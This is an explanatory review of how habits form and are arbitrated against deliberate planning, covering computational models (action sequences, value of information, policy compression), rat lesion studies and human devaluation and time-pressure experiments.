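Collingwood gives the example of a driver who sets out after work to buy milk and absent-mindedly turns towards home. The road and the car match those of many earlier journeys. Only the errand is different, and nothing at the junction shows it. If the driver's intention were one of the cues, the situation would match the earlier ones less well and the habit would be weaker.

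Practice can also lead an agent to stop looking for the cue that distinguishes two situations. Miller and colleagues describe a simulation by Friston and colleagues of an agent in a T-shaped maze. The reward is in the left or right arm, and a coloured cue at the bottom shows which. At first, the agent goes to the cue before choosing an arm. After about 18 trials, it is confident about where the reward is and goes there directly. It can then store the route as a response to its starting position. If the reward later moves, the cue still shows the correct arm, but the agent no longer checks it.

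### Actions that join into sequences

Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, offer a third explanation of habits. They suggest that practice joins actions into sequences, which the agent selects and carries out as single units. The choice of a sequence is goal-directed, but once the sequence begins, the agent performs each action without checking what the previous one achieved.

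Joining actions into a sequence makes planning easier, because the agent compares a few sequences by where they end instead of considering every step. But the agent may carry out the second action even when the result of the first calls for something else. In this theory, two actions join when joining them would lose little reward on average. They stay separate if the best second action often depends on what the first one produced, or if their order keeps changing.

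A rat in a lever experiment repeatedly presses the lever, goes to the food tray, eats and presses again. With enough practice, going to the tray and then pressing could become a single unit, with eating the pellet in the middle. Devaluing the pellet would not change the unit's stored value, because the rat would no longer evaluate what happens inside the unit. The rat would still choose among units in a goal-directed way, but it would use outdated values.

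To look for such sequences in people, the researchers gave 15 volunteers a task with two choices on each trial. The first was between two options, each of which usually led to its own slot machine but led to the other one about 30 per cent of the time. The volunteers then chose one of the machine's two arms and won money or nothing. The better arm on one machine was unrelated to the better arm on the other. Even so, when volunteers repeated their first choice after a win and landed on the other machine, they tended to choose the same arm again. They did not do this when they had changed their first choice, so they were not simply favouring an arm that had just paid. They seem to have repeated the pair of actions as a unit.

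Dezfouli and colleagues also mention a monkey that had learned to press a series of buttons for a reward. When the reward arrived partway through, the monkey still finished the series.

### When the goal changes after the first step

A delivery robot drives from its dock to a junction, then turns left to the post room or right to the storeroom. A delivery to the post room is worth 1, and a delivery to the storeroom is worth 0.5. The robot has learned both values and, after long practice, always goes to the post room. Then, as it reaches the junction, its operator tells it that the post room has closed, so a delivery there is now worth 0.

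| What controls the robot | This trip | Later trips |
|---|---|---|
| Planning at every step | Turns right | Turns right |
| A sequence chosen at the dock | Turns left | Turns right |
| Cached values, with a learning rate of 0.1 | Turns left | Turns left six more times, then right |
| Habit strength alone | Turns left | Keeps turning left |

The robot that uses sequences chose "drive to the junction, turn left" at the dock, when that was the best plan. It does not reconsider at the junction, so it makes one wrong turn. Back at the dock, it compares where its sequences end and chooses the one that leads to the storeroom. If the message had come before it set off, it would have made no mistake, while the robots using cached values or habit strengths would still have turned left.

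Dezfouli and colleagues allow that goal-directed control can interrupt a sequence under way, so a robot that detected the message in time could stop, plan again and avoid even the single mistake. The robot with only habit strengths needs another process to make it turn right, and each left turn until then maintains the habit.

### Telling the three accounts apart

Some findings fit all of the accounts. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson in which rats learned to press two levers for two different foods. After extended training, the rats still responded to devaluation. On the sequence account, this is because no fixed sequence formed, since a visit to the food tray could come before a press on either lever. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the two presses competed and each reached a habit strength of only about 0.5. Supporters of the cached-value account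 argue that an animal with two similar options has to keep planning in case the better one changes.

Experiments could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the training at a time. If the rewards never changed but the rats still used the levers in a variable order, the sequence account predicts that they would stay sensitive to devaluation, while the cached-value account predicts that they would eventually form habits. If the rats pressed one lever much more often than the other, still in no fixed order, the repetition account predicts a habit for that lever even if both earned the same reward per press.

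Dezfouli and colleagues' theory also predicts that animals will use sequences less when no rewards are coming, because acting quickly then gains them less. To test this, the researchers trained 20 rats to press a lever for sugar solution until each had earned about 450 rewards, and then made half of them averse to the solution. In a ten-minute test without sugar, both groups pressed at similar rates for the first five minutes. As predicted, the averse rats pressed significantly less in the last five.

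A learner with only cached values would not produce this result, because when no food arrives, its presses lose value at the same rate whether or not it is averse to the food. The repetition account might explain the result, because habit strength falls whenever the rats do something else, which would let goal-directed control regain influence. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the missing sugar may also have made the test seem like a new situation to the rats.

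The slot-machine results are more useful for separating the accounts. People repeated the pair of actions mainly after a win, which repetition alone does not explain. They also repeated the arm only if they had repeated their first choice, which a cached value for each arm does not explain. But the task was short and its rewards changed often, so the sequences may differ from habits that form over weeks.

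Performing an action often and having a habit of performing it may depend on different mechanisms. *How Two Brain Circuits Drive Habit Formation and Strength* (2026), a notice from the Japanese brain research programme Brain/MINDS, reports that one circuit controls whether a behaviour becomes a habit and another controls how much the animal performs it. A model in which habit strength depends only on how often an action is performed would need an addition to explain that.

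A more direct test would combine Greenstreet and colleagues' method with devaluation. Researchers could train mice briefly enough that their choices would normally still be goal-directed, and boost dopamine in the tail of the striatum each time a mouse made a particular response. They would then devalue the reward and test the mice without delivering it. If action prediction errors create habits, the stimulated mice should keep responding, while mice given the same training without stimulation should stop. Under the cached-value account, the two groups should not differ in this way, because the stimulation does not act as a reward.

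## When it pays to act without deliberating

Using a habit saves work, however the agent stores it, because looking up a response is easier than working one out. In a stable world, this saving can make habits worthwhile even for an agent that plans perfectly. But the agent also needs a way to choose between the stored response and deliberation for its next action, which researchers call arbitration. If arbitration relies on the wrong information, the agent can keep using a habit even when it already knows enough to do better.

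### What deliberation costs

Planning takes time because each added step multiplies the number of possible plans. An agent with three actions at each step has 9 two-step plans to compare, 243 five-step plans and 59,049 ten-step plans. With a stored policy, it looks up one action per step, however long the task.

Animals seem to take time to deliberate mainly early in training. Keramati and colleagues point to rats that pause at a junction in a maze and turn their heads towards one path and then the other before choosing. Rats do this much less after long training. People also take longer to respond when they have more responses to choose from, but the number stops mattering once they are well practised.

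Deliberation also uses memory. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which people made pairs of choices to win money. A model-free learner would tend to repeat a first choice that had won money, while a planner would also consider whether that choice had led where it usually leads. On trials when people also had to remember two numbers, they showed almost no sign of planning.

Even keeping track of the current goal can make learning harder. Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, asked people to learn which of three keys to press for each of six pictures. A correct press sometimes earned a point and sometimes produced an abstract image that the experimenters had labelled as the goal at the start of the trial. People learned less well from goal images than from points, even when the goal was always the same image,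 and did worse still as the number of different goals rose from one to four. In a second experiment, they learned better when a single feature, such as a solid fill, identified every goal. Molinaro and Collins suggest that people compress consistent goals into a simple rule, which frees memory for learning.

An agent may gain nothing from the extra effort of planning. If its cached values are accurate, planning leads to the same actions but takes longer. Kool and colleagues report that in simulations of the paired-choice task, agents that planned more did not earn more.

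Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, measured the trade-off in simulated tasks such as steering a robot arm around obstacles. Their agent learned when to use a reactive policy, trained on only half of the tasks, and when to use a planner with an accurate model of all of them. Each action took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for each step planned. With the robot arm, always reacting took 132 units on average, always making long plans took 30, and switching between the two took 12. When planning took longer, the agent reacted more often, sometimes even where its reactive policy was poor, because the time saved outweighed the benefit of a better action. In three of the tasks, the researchers also kept training the reactive policy on the planner's actions, and the agent eventually stopped planning.

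### Relying on the more certain estimate

Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain estimates the value of each action both by planning and from its cache, and uses the less uncertain estimate. In their model, each system has a probability distribution for the value, whose variance measures the system's uncertainty. If planning gives a lever press a value of 0.7 with a variance of 0.01, and the cache gives it 0.9 with a variance of 0.02, the agent uses 0.7 because that estimate has the smaller variance.

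Uncertainty here means not knowing an action's value, so an agent can be certain of the value even when the reward is unpredictable. For example, if an agent knows that a lever gives a reward at random half the time, it knows what pressing the lever is worth.

Early in training, planning gives the more certain estimate because it can use each new experience at once, while cached values take longer to update. But searching through possible futures introduces errors, which Daw and colleagues represent as noise that grows with each step. Recalling a cached value adds almost no noise, so after enough training, the cached value of a press can become more certain than the planned estimate. Neither estimate becomes completely certain, because the task might change and old observations gradually become less relevant.

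The rule also predicts which actions will become habits. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food and going to the tray is one, so planning is less noisy for going to the tray. In simulations, the cache took control of lever pressing, but planning still controlled going to the tray. Daw and colleagues cite an experiment in which heavily trained rats behaved this way, although the result for the tray was significant only when the researchers pooled several groups. Planning also stayed in control when the simulated agent had two actions that earned different foods, because the agent had less experience of each.

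One problem is that both systems in this model work out their values every time, so the agent saves no effort by using the cache. Keramati and colleagues point out that the agent's response times should therefore stay the same throughout training, whereas animals and people get faster.

### Weighing the value of information

Keramati and colleagues' own rule decides whether to deliberate before any deliberation takes place. The agent deliberates about action a in situation s if:

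VPI(s, a) > R̄τ

- VPI(s, a) is the value of perfect information, which is how much extra reward the agent can expect if it learns the exact value of the action.
- R̄ is the average reward it has been receiving per unit of time.
- τ is the time that deliberation takes.

The right-hand side is the reward the agent could have earned while it was thinking.

Information is valuable here only if it changes what the agent does. This can happen when an action that seemed inferior turns out to be the best, or when the apparent best turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The agent cannot know in advance what it will find, so it averages the possible gains using the probability distributions that the habit system has stored.

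Suppose the agent knows that pressing a lever is worth exactly 1.0. It can also pull a chain, whose value it is less sure of. Its estimate for the chain is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If m is the value of the press, the value of perfect information about the chain is:

VPI = σφ(z) − (m − μ)[1 − Φ(z)], where z = (m − μ)/σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the proportion of the curve below z.

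Suppose that early in training the chain's value has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so z is 1. The chain then has about a 16 per cent chance of being worth more than 1.0. If it is, switching to it would gain the agent 0.26 on average. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of about 0.042.

If the agent has been earning 0.1 per unit of time and deliberation takes 0.2 units, deliberating costs 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The information is worth about twice that, so the agent deliberates. With more experience, its estimate for the chain becomes more precise:

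| Standard deviation of the chain's value | Value of perfect information | Deliberate at a cost of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.042 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.0202 | Yes, just |
| 0.3 | 0.006 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.000000005 | No |

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance that the chain is better than the lever is less than one in three million, so the agent can choose even though the chain's exact value is still uncertain. The agent also gives up more reward by deliberating when rewards are plentiful. If it were earning 0.4 per unit of time, it would give up 0.08 by deliberating, and it would not deliberate even at a standard deviation of 0.5.

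Keramati and colleagues simulated devaluation after 40 or 240 training trials. Their agent stopped deliberating after almost 100 trials, so devaluation changed its behaviour immediately after 40 trials but not after 240. As the test without food went on, the average reward fell, so the agent gave up less reward by taking time to deliberate. The cached values of the two available actions also moved closer together, which made information about them more valuable. Eventually the heavily trained agent began deliberating again and adjusted its behaviour.

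If two levers earn equally valuable foods, their value distributions always overlap, so the agent keeps deliberating however long it trains. If one food is clearly better, Keramati and colleagues predict that the choice will become habitual. They read Daw and colleagues' rule as predicting that it will stay goal-directed. They knew of no experiment that had tested these conflicting predictions.

Keramati and colleagues' rule assumes that deliberation reveals the true values. They accept that the rule would waste an agent's time if the agent had no accurate model to plan with, as may happen when it is new to a task. More deliberation may not help either. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compares people solving puzzles with language models that write out their reasoning before answering. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts tended to take longer than their failed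 ones, but the models wrote more when they failed.

### When an instruction changes the goal

Suppose that after long training, when the standard deviation for the chain is 0.1, somebody tells the agent that the lever's food is now harmful. Pressing the lever is then worth −1, and pulling the chain is still worth 0.5. If the agent deliberated, it would switch to the chain and gain 1.5, 75 times the penalty for deliberating.

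Under Keramati and colleagues' rule, the agent does not deliberate. It calculates the value of information from the habit's stored distributions, in which the lever is still worth 1.0 and the chain about 0.5, so the result is still 0.000000005. The reward it expects to give up by deliberating hasn't changed either, because that estimate uses the average reward it has received in the past. The agent therefore presses the lever, even though its planning system may already have the new information and would choose correctly if it were used.

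Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that verbal instructions have no effect on arbitration in their model, although people seem able, at least in some cases, to override a habit when told of a change. Their rule therefore does not fully account for human behaviour. It has a similar problem with hunger. An animal that has just eaten has less to lose by stopping to think, but its average reward changes only with further experience.

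The rule has this weakness because the agent uses only what the habit system has stored, so that it doesn't have to plan in order to decide whether to plan. Keramati and colleagues suggest an experiment to test whether animals really choose between habit and planning this way. A rat would get moderate training in finding food in one arm of a T-shaped maze, then spend a few trials inside that arm while food arrived at random or not at all. This should make its planning system less certain without affecting its habit. The experimenter would then start the rat from the opposite end, as in Tolman's plus-shaped maze. If the rat made its trained turn, their rule would be wrong.

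Daw and colleagues' rule considers the planning system's uncertainty, so an instruction could affect which system takes control. But the instruction leaves the variance of the cached value unchanged, and planning takes control only if its variance is smaller. An instruction to pursue an unfamiliar goal might make planning less certain and so favour the habit. Daw and colleagues offer a related explanation for why some rats must taste a devalued food before they stop working for it. They propose that tasting the food confirms its new value, which makes planning certain enough to take control.

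An artificial agent can have the same weakness. Labiosa and Hanna's agent decides when to plan based partly on how uncertain its reactive policy is. That policy consists of four neural networks, and in tasks with continuous movements the agent measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. If all four had learned the same outdated response, they would agree on it and the measured uncertainty would be low. The agent also tracks its recent distance from the goal, so it might detect a lack of progress, but only after acting. Labiosa and Hanna did not test this kind of change, and they leave open whether their method can cope with a reactive policy that gets worse.

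### Why simple policies favour common actions

A stored policy has costs of its own, because the agent has to remember what to do in each situation and tell the situations apart. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, measure this cost by how much the agent's actions depend on its situation. They call this policy complexity, and define it as the mutual information between situations and actions:

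I(S; A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s)/P(a)]

- P(s) is how often situation s occurs.
- π(a | s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in that situation.
- P(a) is how often it takes that action across all situations.
- The first sum covers all situations and the second covers all actions.

If the agent does the same thing in every state, π(a | s) equals P(a) and the complexity is zero. Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2.

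Policy compression means accepting a simpler policy, usually at some cost in reward. When there is a limit on complexity, the policy that earns the most reward has the form:

π(a | s) ∝ P(a)e^(βQ(s, a))

Q(s, a) is the expected reward, and β sets how strongly that reward influences the choice. A tighter limit on complexity means a lower β. The factor P(a) makes the agent favour actions it often takes in other situations, even if they earn no more in this one.

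Consider a driver who should go straight home on nine evenings out of ten and to a shop on the tenth. Going to the right place is worth 1 and going to the wrong place is worth 0. Always taking the errand into account requires 0.47 bits per evening. Always driving home requires none, and is still right 90 per cent of the time. Solving the equation for this case gives the best policies between these extremes:

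| β | Policy complexity, in bits | Errand evenings on which the driver goes home |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.19 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.34 | 16% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 6% |

The driver makes nearly all of these mistakes on errand evenings. Under a tight enough limit, the best policy ignores errands completely.

Lai and Gershman tested the theory with 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, two of the pictures each had two keys that always earned a reward, and one of those keys also earned a reward for the third picture. People preferred this shared key, though the other key earned just as much. In another task, the researchers cut the time allowed for each response from two seconds to one. People then pressed the most common key more often for the picture where it was wrong, but didn't make other kinds of errors more often. A standard reinforcement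 learning model predicts neither result.

These preferences resemble the effects of habit strength, except that P(a) depends on how often the agent takes an action overall, not in one particular situation. Lai and Gershman found a preference for common actions, but they did not devalue any outcomes, so their results don't show whether those actions had become insensitive to their outcomes.

A simple policy can still take a lot of computation. A driver who compares every route each evening but always chooses the same road has a policy with zero complexity. The limits on planning and on policy complexity are therefore separate reasons to act without using all the available information. People seem to take policy complexity into account when choosing a strategy. Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025) found that their participants' behaviour was best fitted by assuming that mental effort rises with the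 square of policy complexity.

Simplifying a policy can remove the information that identifies the goal. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, trained an agent with two neural networks. The default policy was penalized for complexity. The control policy determined the agent's actions and was penalized for differing from the default. A cue indicated which of two locations the agent had to reach, and one location was the goal more often than the other. With both networks, the agent could reach either location. When the researchers removed the control policy, the agent went to the more common location regardless of the cue. The default policy had learned to ignore the cue because it added too little to predictions of the control policy's actions.

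The compression also helped the agent learn new tasks after training on related ones, and it did so faster than an agent without the penalties. But in a simulation where rewards stopped depending on an action, the agent took longer to give up the action if it had trained for longer. By then the default policy strongly favoured the action, and the control policy incurred a penalty for departing from that default.

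### Habits worth forming and habits worth keeping

A habit that was rational to form can become irrational to follow. In the lever example, the agent saves 0.02 each time it acts without deliberating, so over 1,000 presses in a stable world it saves 20 and loses almost nothing. Once the food becomes harmful, each press yields 1.5 less than pulling the chain.

With a learning rate of 0.1, the cached value of pressing falls from 1.0 to 0.46 after three harmful presses, and the agent switches to the chain. Those three presses lose 4.5, which is what the agent saves over 225 choices by not deliberating. If changes like this happen less than once every 225 choices, the habit is still worth having overall. An agent with a fixed policy keeps pressing and loses 1.5 each time, so after 14 harmful presses it has lost more than it saved over 1,000 earlier ones.

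Lai and Gershman's formula for policy compression likewise gives the best policy for a particular mix of situations, but an agent that has learned that policy does not automatically switch when the mix changes. For example, driving home every evening is an efficient policy when errands are rare. If the driver had an errand every evening, always going to the shop would be just as simple and would earn more reward.

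An agent cannot reconsider everything all the time, which is a good reason to keep a habit when the agent has no sign of a change. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance on each press that the food has become harmful, and that the agent would lose 4.5 by missing the change. Deliberating before every press would avoid an average loss of 0.0045 but would itself lose the agent 0.02, so it would not be worthwhile. This reason no longer holds once somebody has told the agent about the change, because deliberating still loses 0.02 but is now certain to gain 1.5.

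## What experiments on animals and people show

In Keramati and colleagues' model of arbitration, an agent can perform an action even when it has all the information it needs to stop. Experiments suggest that rats do this too. When researchers disable certain brain regions in heavily trained rats, the rats start adjusting to devaluation again, so they must have known all along what the lever produced. Experiments on people are harder to interpret. Several laboratories have trained people for days without making them less sensitive to devaluation, and the clearest signs of habit have come from people who had to respond within a fraction of a second.

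### Disabling habits in rats

The dorsolateral striatum, the upper outer part of the striatum, is one of the regions involved. In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged it in some rats and gave others sham surgery, which leaves the brain intact. The rats then learned to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits. After the sugar was devalued, the rats with intact brains kept pressing, but the lesioned rats pressed less. According to the review *Dorsal Striatal Circuits for Habits, Compulsions and Addictions*, rats with this damage stay goal-directed even after extended training. Damage to the neighbouring dorsomedial striatum makes habits appear early.

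Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found a similar contrast between two parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. In *Coordination of actions and habits in the medial prefrontal cortex of rats* (2003), they damaged either the infralimbic or the prelimbic region and tested the rats after limited and extended training:

| Rats | After limited training | After extended training |
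|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | Adjust to devaluation | Do not adjust |
| Infralimbic lesion | Adjust | Adjust |
| Prelimbic lesion | Do not adjust | Do not adjust |

The rats with prelimbic lesions ignored devaluation even after too little training for a normal rat to form a habit. Their goal-directed control seems to have been too weak to guide the action. A devaluation test alone could not distinguish them from overtrained rats with strong habits, and most of the experiments on people have the same ambiguity.

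A lesion made before training also cannot show what a normal rat with a habit knows, because the lesioned rat may never have formed the habit. In *Inactivation of the infralimbic prefrontal cortex reinstates goal-directed responding in overtrained rats*, Coutureau and Killcross (2003) let the habit form and then temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Switching off a brain region cannot teach a rat that the lever produces a particular food, so the rats must already have known this while they were pressing out of habit.

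Rats can also regain goal-directed control without surgery or drugs. Bouton describes overtrained rats that did so after they unexpectedly received a different food. Their knowledge of the original outcome had evidently survived the extended training.

Smith and Graybiel point out that the infralimbic cortex has no direct connection to the dorsolateral striatum, although disrupting either one can make a habitual action sensitive to its outcome. They conclude that the regions that promote habits are widely spread. *The Role Of Infralimbic Cortex In Switching Between An Instrumental Behavior's Status* describes rats that had learned the same response as a habit in one setting and as a goal-directed action in another. Inactivating the infralimbic cortex turned the goal-directed action into a habit. The region may therefore help to switch between habitual and goal-directed control in either direction,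 so it would be too simple to call it the place where habits are stored.

These experiments include the devaluation test that Greenstreet and colleagues' work on the tail of the striatum lacked. They do not settle whether habits come from cached values or from repetition, because in both accounts a separate system can retain knowledge of the outcome. They also depend on extended training producing a habit, and *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) cites several rodent studies in which extended training did not produce one.

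### Training people for longer

For years, only one experiment, published by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had shown that extended training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment. Hungry volunteers lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, with a different abstract picture for each snack. Sixteen trained for one day and 15 for three. After training, they ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and the researchers then tested them without delivering any more food.

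People who had trained for one day pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing for it. Activity also increased with practice in the posterior putamen, which researchers regard as the human counterpart of the rat's dorsolateral striatum. De Wit and colleagues caution that this activity may not have been related to people's sensitivity to devaluation.

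They then report five attempts of their own to produce habits through practice, carried out between 2011 and 2016 with 304 people in all:

| Task | People | Training compared | How one outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one wrist's electrodes |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per picture | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
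| Press a key to win tokens | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per picture, in the same people | Some tokens now lost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | One or three days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | One or three days | People were offered as much of one snack as they wanted |

None of the five experiments showed that extended training made people less sensitive to devaluation. In the shock and noise experiments, people cut their responses to the now-harmless signal by 74 and 79 per cent, and hardly changed their responses to the other signal. People who had practised avoiding the noise 96 times adjusted at least as well as those who had practised 48 times.

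The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's procedure, but without the scanner. In the first, people who trained for one day pressed 1,897 times on average, and those who trained for three days pressed 8,642 times. In the second, the averages were 2,105 and 11,407. In both experiments, the two groups were about equally sensitive to devaluation. De Wit and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the token experiment and both snack experiments, the results were about four times as likely if training had no influence on sensitivity as if it had some. The Bayes factors for shocks and noise were inconclusive.

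The samples were also larger than Tricomi's. If the effect were as large as the one she found, a total of 16 people would have given an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. That calculation is less relevant to the first three experiments, whose tasks were very different from hers.

People in the popcorn experiment also rated how automatic their pressing had felt. Those who had trained for three days agreed more strongly that they pressed without having to remember to, but their overall automaticity score was not significantly higher. Practice may have made pressing feel more automatic without making it a habit.

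De Wit and colleagues suggest two reasons why Tricomi's result might have differed. First, the scanner was noisy and perhaps stressful, which could encourage habits. Second, the instructions differed slightly. Both laboratories told people that they could stop pressing if they no longer wanted the food, but Tricomi's volunteers heard this only on the first day. Her one-day group was tested that same day, while her three-day group was tested two days later and may simply have been less aware that they could stop.

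Later research makes the scanner an unlikely explanation. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a replication by Gera and colleagues that did use a scanner, and a preregistered study by Pool and colleagues at several sites. Neither found an effect of extended training. But both teams noticed that most people in both groups had barely adjusted to devaluation. They proposed that one day of the task was enough to create habits, which would leave extra training with little to add.

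This is hard to reconcile with Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' own experiment, which used money instead of snacks. They sorted people by how much their responses had changed, and the more sensitive group included 56 per cent of those with one day of training and 77 per cent of those with three. If habits had already formed on the first day, more practice should not have made people more flexible. The researchers suggest that the extra practice made people more familiar with the task, so the instructions about devaluation confused them less.

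They also found a flaw in this way of sorting people. Someone who pressed very little in training and then stopped pressing for the devalued outcome could still count as insensitive, because their pressing changed only a little. Some people whom these studies labelled as habitual may therefore have completely stopped pressing for that outcome.

Other tests have produced similar results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports no sign of habits when, after three days of training, researchers changed whether people had to act to earn the outcome. In *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress*, people who received five times as much training at avoiding something unpleasant were no more habitual than those who received less, but all their training took place in a single session.

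A few days may be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* notes that laboratory experiments usually pack training into a few long sessions in an unfamiliar place, whereas everyday habits form over weeks in familiar surroundings. It reports that a task designed to avoid these limits produced habits.

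### Forcing people to respond quickly

People may also form habits in these experiments and then override them. In the snack tests, they could take as long as they liked before pressing. If the habitual response comes to mind first and the goal-directed one slightly later, someone who waits can avoid acting on the habit, however strong it is.

Robert Hardwick and colleagues tested this idea in a 2019 experiment, described in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023). People learned which of four keys to press for each of four pictures. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and another stopped once they had learned the responses, after about 40 trials on average. Everyone then learned a new rule that swapped the correct keys for two of the pictures.

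In the test, people heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The researchers showed the picture at a random moment before that tone to vary how long people had to prepare. When time was short, people who had practised for four days pressed the old key more often than those who had practised briefly. The two groups did equally well when they had more than 600 milliseconds.

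Suppose a picture brings the old key to mind after 300 milliseconds, but working out the new key takes 600. Someone who has to respond at 450 milliseconds will press the old key, but the same person will press the new one if given 700 milliseconds to prepare. The habit is the same in both cases, but a test without a time limit would not detect it.

Both groups had to learn the same revised rule, so the extra errors in the well-practised group must be related to their extra practice, not just to being rushed or to the rule being new. Their performance with more time shows that they had learned the new rule too. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar pattern when people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with more training were biased towards the more practised set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but the bias had largely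 gone by two and a half to three seconds.

Hardwick's test changed the correct action, which is closer to giving an agent a new task than to devaluing an outcome. Rafei and colleagues gave two groups the same training and then a different test to find out whether time pressure would also reveal insensitivity to devaluation.

Two groups, of 28 and 29 people, helped a character called Sam to meet people or visit nature by contacting four organisations, two for each purpose. They had to learn whether Sam should phone each organisation's office or cycle there, and completed 1,440 trials over six days. The group of 28 then learned that two organisations wanted to be contacted the other way. The group of 29 learned that Sam was bored with either people or nature, and that they should stop responding to the organisations that led to whichever one bored him. In both tests, people had between 0.2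 and 1.4 seconds to prepare.

The first group behaved much as Hardwick's volunteers had. With less than half a second to prepare, they responded correctly on 89 per cent of trials when the rule had stayed the same but only 64 per cent when it had changed. When they had more than 1.1 seconds, they pressed the old key 28 percentage points less often.

Time pressure had much less effect on how people responded to devaluation. Even with less than half a second to prepare, they correctly held back on about 83 per cent of trials with the unwanted outcome, and more time did not significantly change this. They also failed to respond on about a fifth of trials with the outcome Sam still wanted, so time pressure seems to have made them hold back in general. Rafei and colleagues corrected for this with an index on which 0 means people fully adjusted and 1 means they did not adjust at all. From the shortest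 to the longest preparation times, the average fell from 0.50 to 0.10 when the correct response had changed, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 after devaluation.

One reason may be that people can easily avoid a habitual mistake by doing nothing. Du and Haith, cited by Rafei and colleagues, found much stronger evidence of habits after a day of training when people had to replace one response with another than when they had to withhold it. However, they found that extensive practice made responses harder to withhold when the responses relied on links people had learned long before the experiment, such as A with 1 and B with 2.

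Rafei and colleagues did not include a group with little training, so their experiment cannot show how many of the errors came from practice. They also allowed only two responses, which makes it hard to tell a habitual error from a random guess. Hardwick's four keys made this easier, because someone pressing at random would often choose a key that had never been correct for that picture.

### People who plan more adjust more

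Another way to study habits is to measure how people learn an action before devaluing its outcome. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, did this online with 90 people. On each trial, people chose between two pictures. Each picture led to its own box 70 per cent of the time and to the other picture's box 30 per cent of the time. The box then paid out a coin or nothing. They played one version of the game for gold coins and another for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents, and each choice cost one cent.

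Unusual transitions show how someone is learning, as in the paired-choice task that Kool and colleagues describe. If picture A usually leads to box 1 but this time leads to box 2 and a coin, a model-free learner would choose A again, while a model-based learner would switch to picture B, which is more likely to lead back to box 2. Most people show a mixture of the two patterns.

After 200 trials, Gillan and colleagues told people that their container for one kind of coin was full, so any more coins of that kind would be worthless. People then had ten chances to choose in each version of the game, without seeing the results. Anyone who kept playing for the worthless coins wasted a cent each time.

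People who had learned in a more model-based way were better at playing only for the coins that still had value. The regression coefficient for the model-based pattern was 0.08 for someone of average sensitivity to devaluation, 0.18 for someone one standard deviation more sensitive, and about zero for someone one standard deviation less sensitive. The model-free pattern was equally strong regardless of people's sensitivity to devaluation.

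This supports part of the theory linking reinforcement learning to habits. People who consider where their actions lead while learning are also more likely to notice when an action is no longer worthwhile. But if habits come from model-free learning, the people who relied on it most should also have been the least sensitive to devaluation, and they were not. Habits may depend on something other than cached values, as Miller and colleagues propose, or the devaluation test may mainly detect differences in goal-directed control.

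The title's claim that model-based learning protects against habits is stronger than the evidence, because Gillan and colleagues did not change how people learned. People with better memory or attention might do better on both tasks. In *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* (2016), Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues gave 28 people two separate tests and found a modest relationship between model-based learning and sensitivity to devaluation, but none for model-free learning. Differences in cognitive abilities such as visual short-term memory seemed to explain at least part of the relationship.

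### Strong habits or weak goal-directed control

De Wit and colleagues argue that devaluation tests in people mostly measure goal-directed control. If so, people who fail them may be more like the rats with prelimbic lesions than the overtrained rats. Their habits might be no stronger than anyone else's, but they would be worse at using what they know about the outcome.

Varying the length of training is one way to separate the two explanations. A habit should grow stronger with practice, while a general weakness in goal-directed control should affect new and well-practised actions alike. Tests without time pressure have mostly found no effect of practice, which counts against strong habits as the explanation for errors in those tests. People may still have habits that they can override.

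Response time helps researchers detect such habits if they also compare different amounts of training. Slow goal-directed control could cause early errors by itself, but it does not easily explain why thousands of extra trials would increase errors towards the old response only when people are rushed. Hardwick's results therefore suggest that practice had strengthened a habit. Goal-directed control still matters, because the habit causes an error only if the new response is not ready in time.

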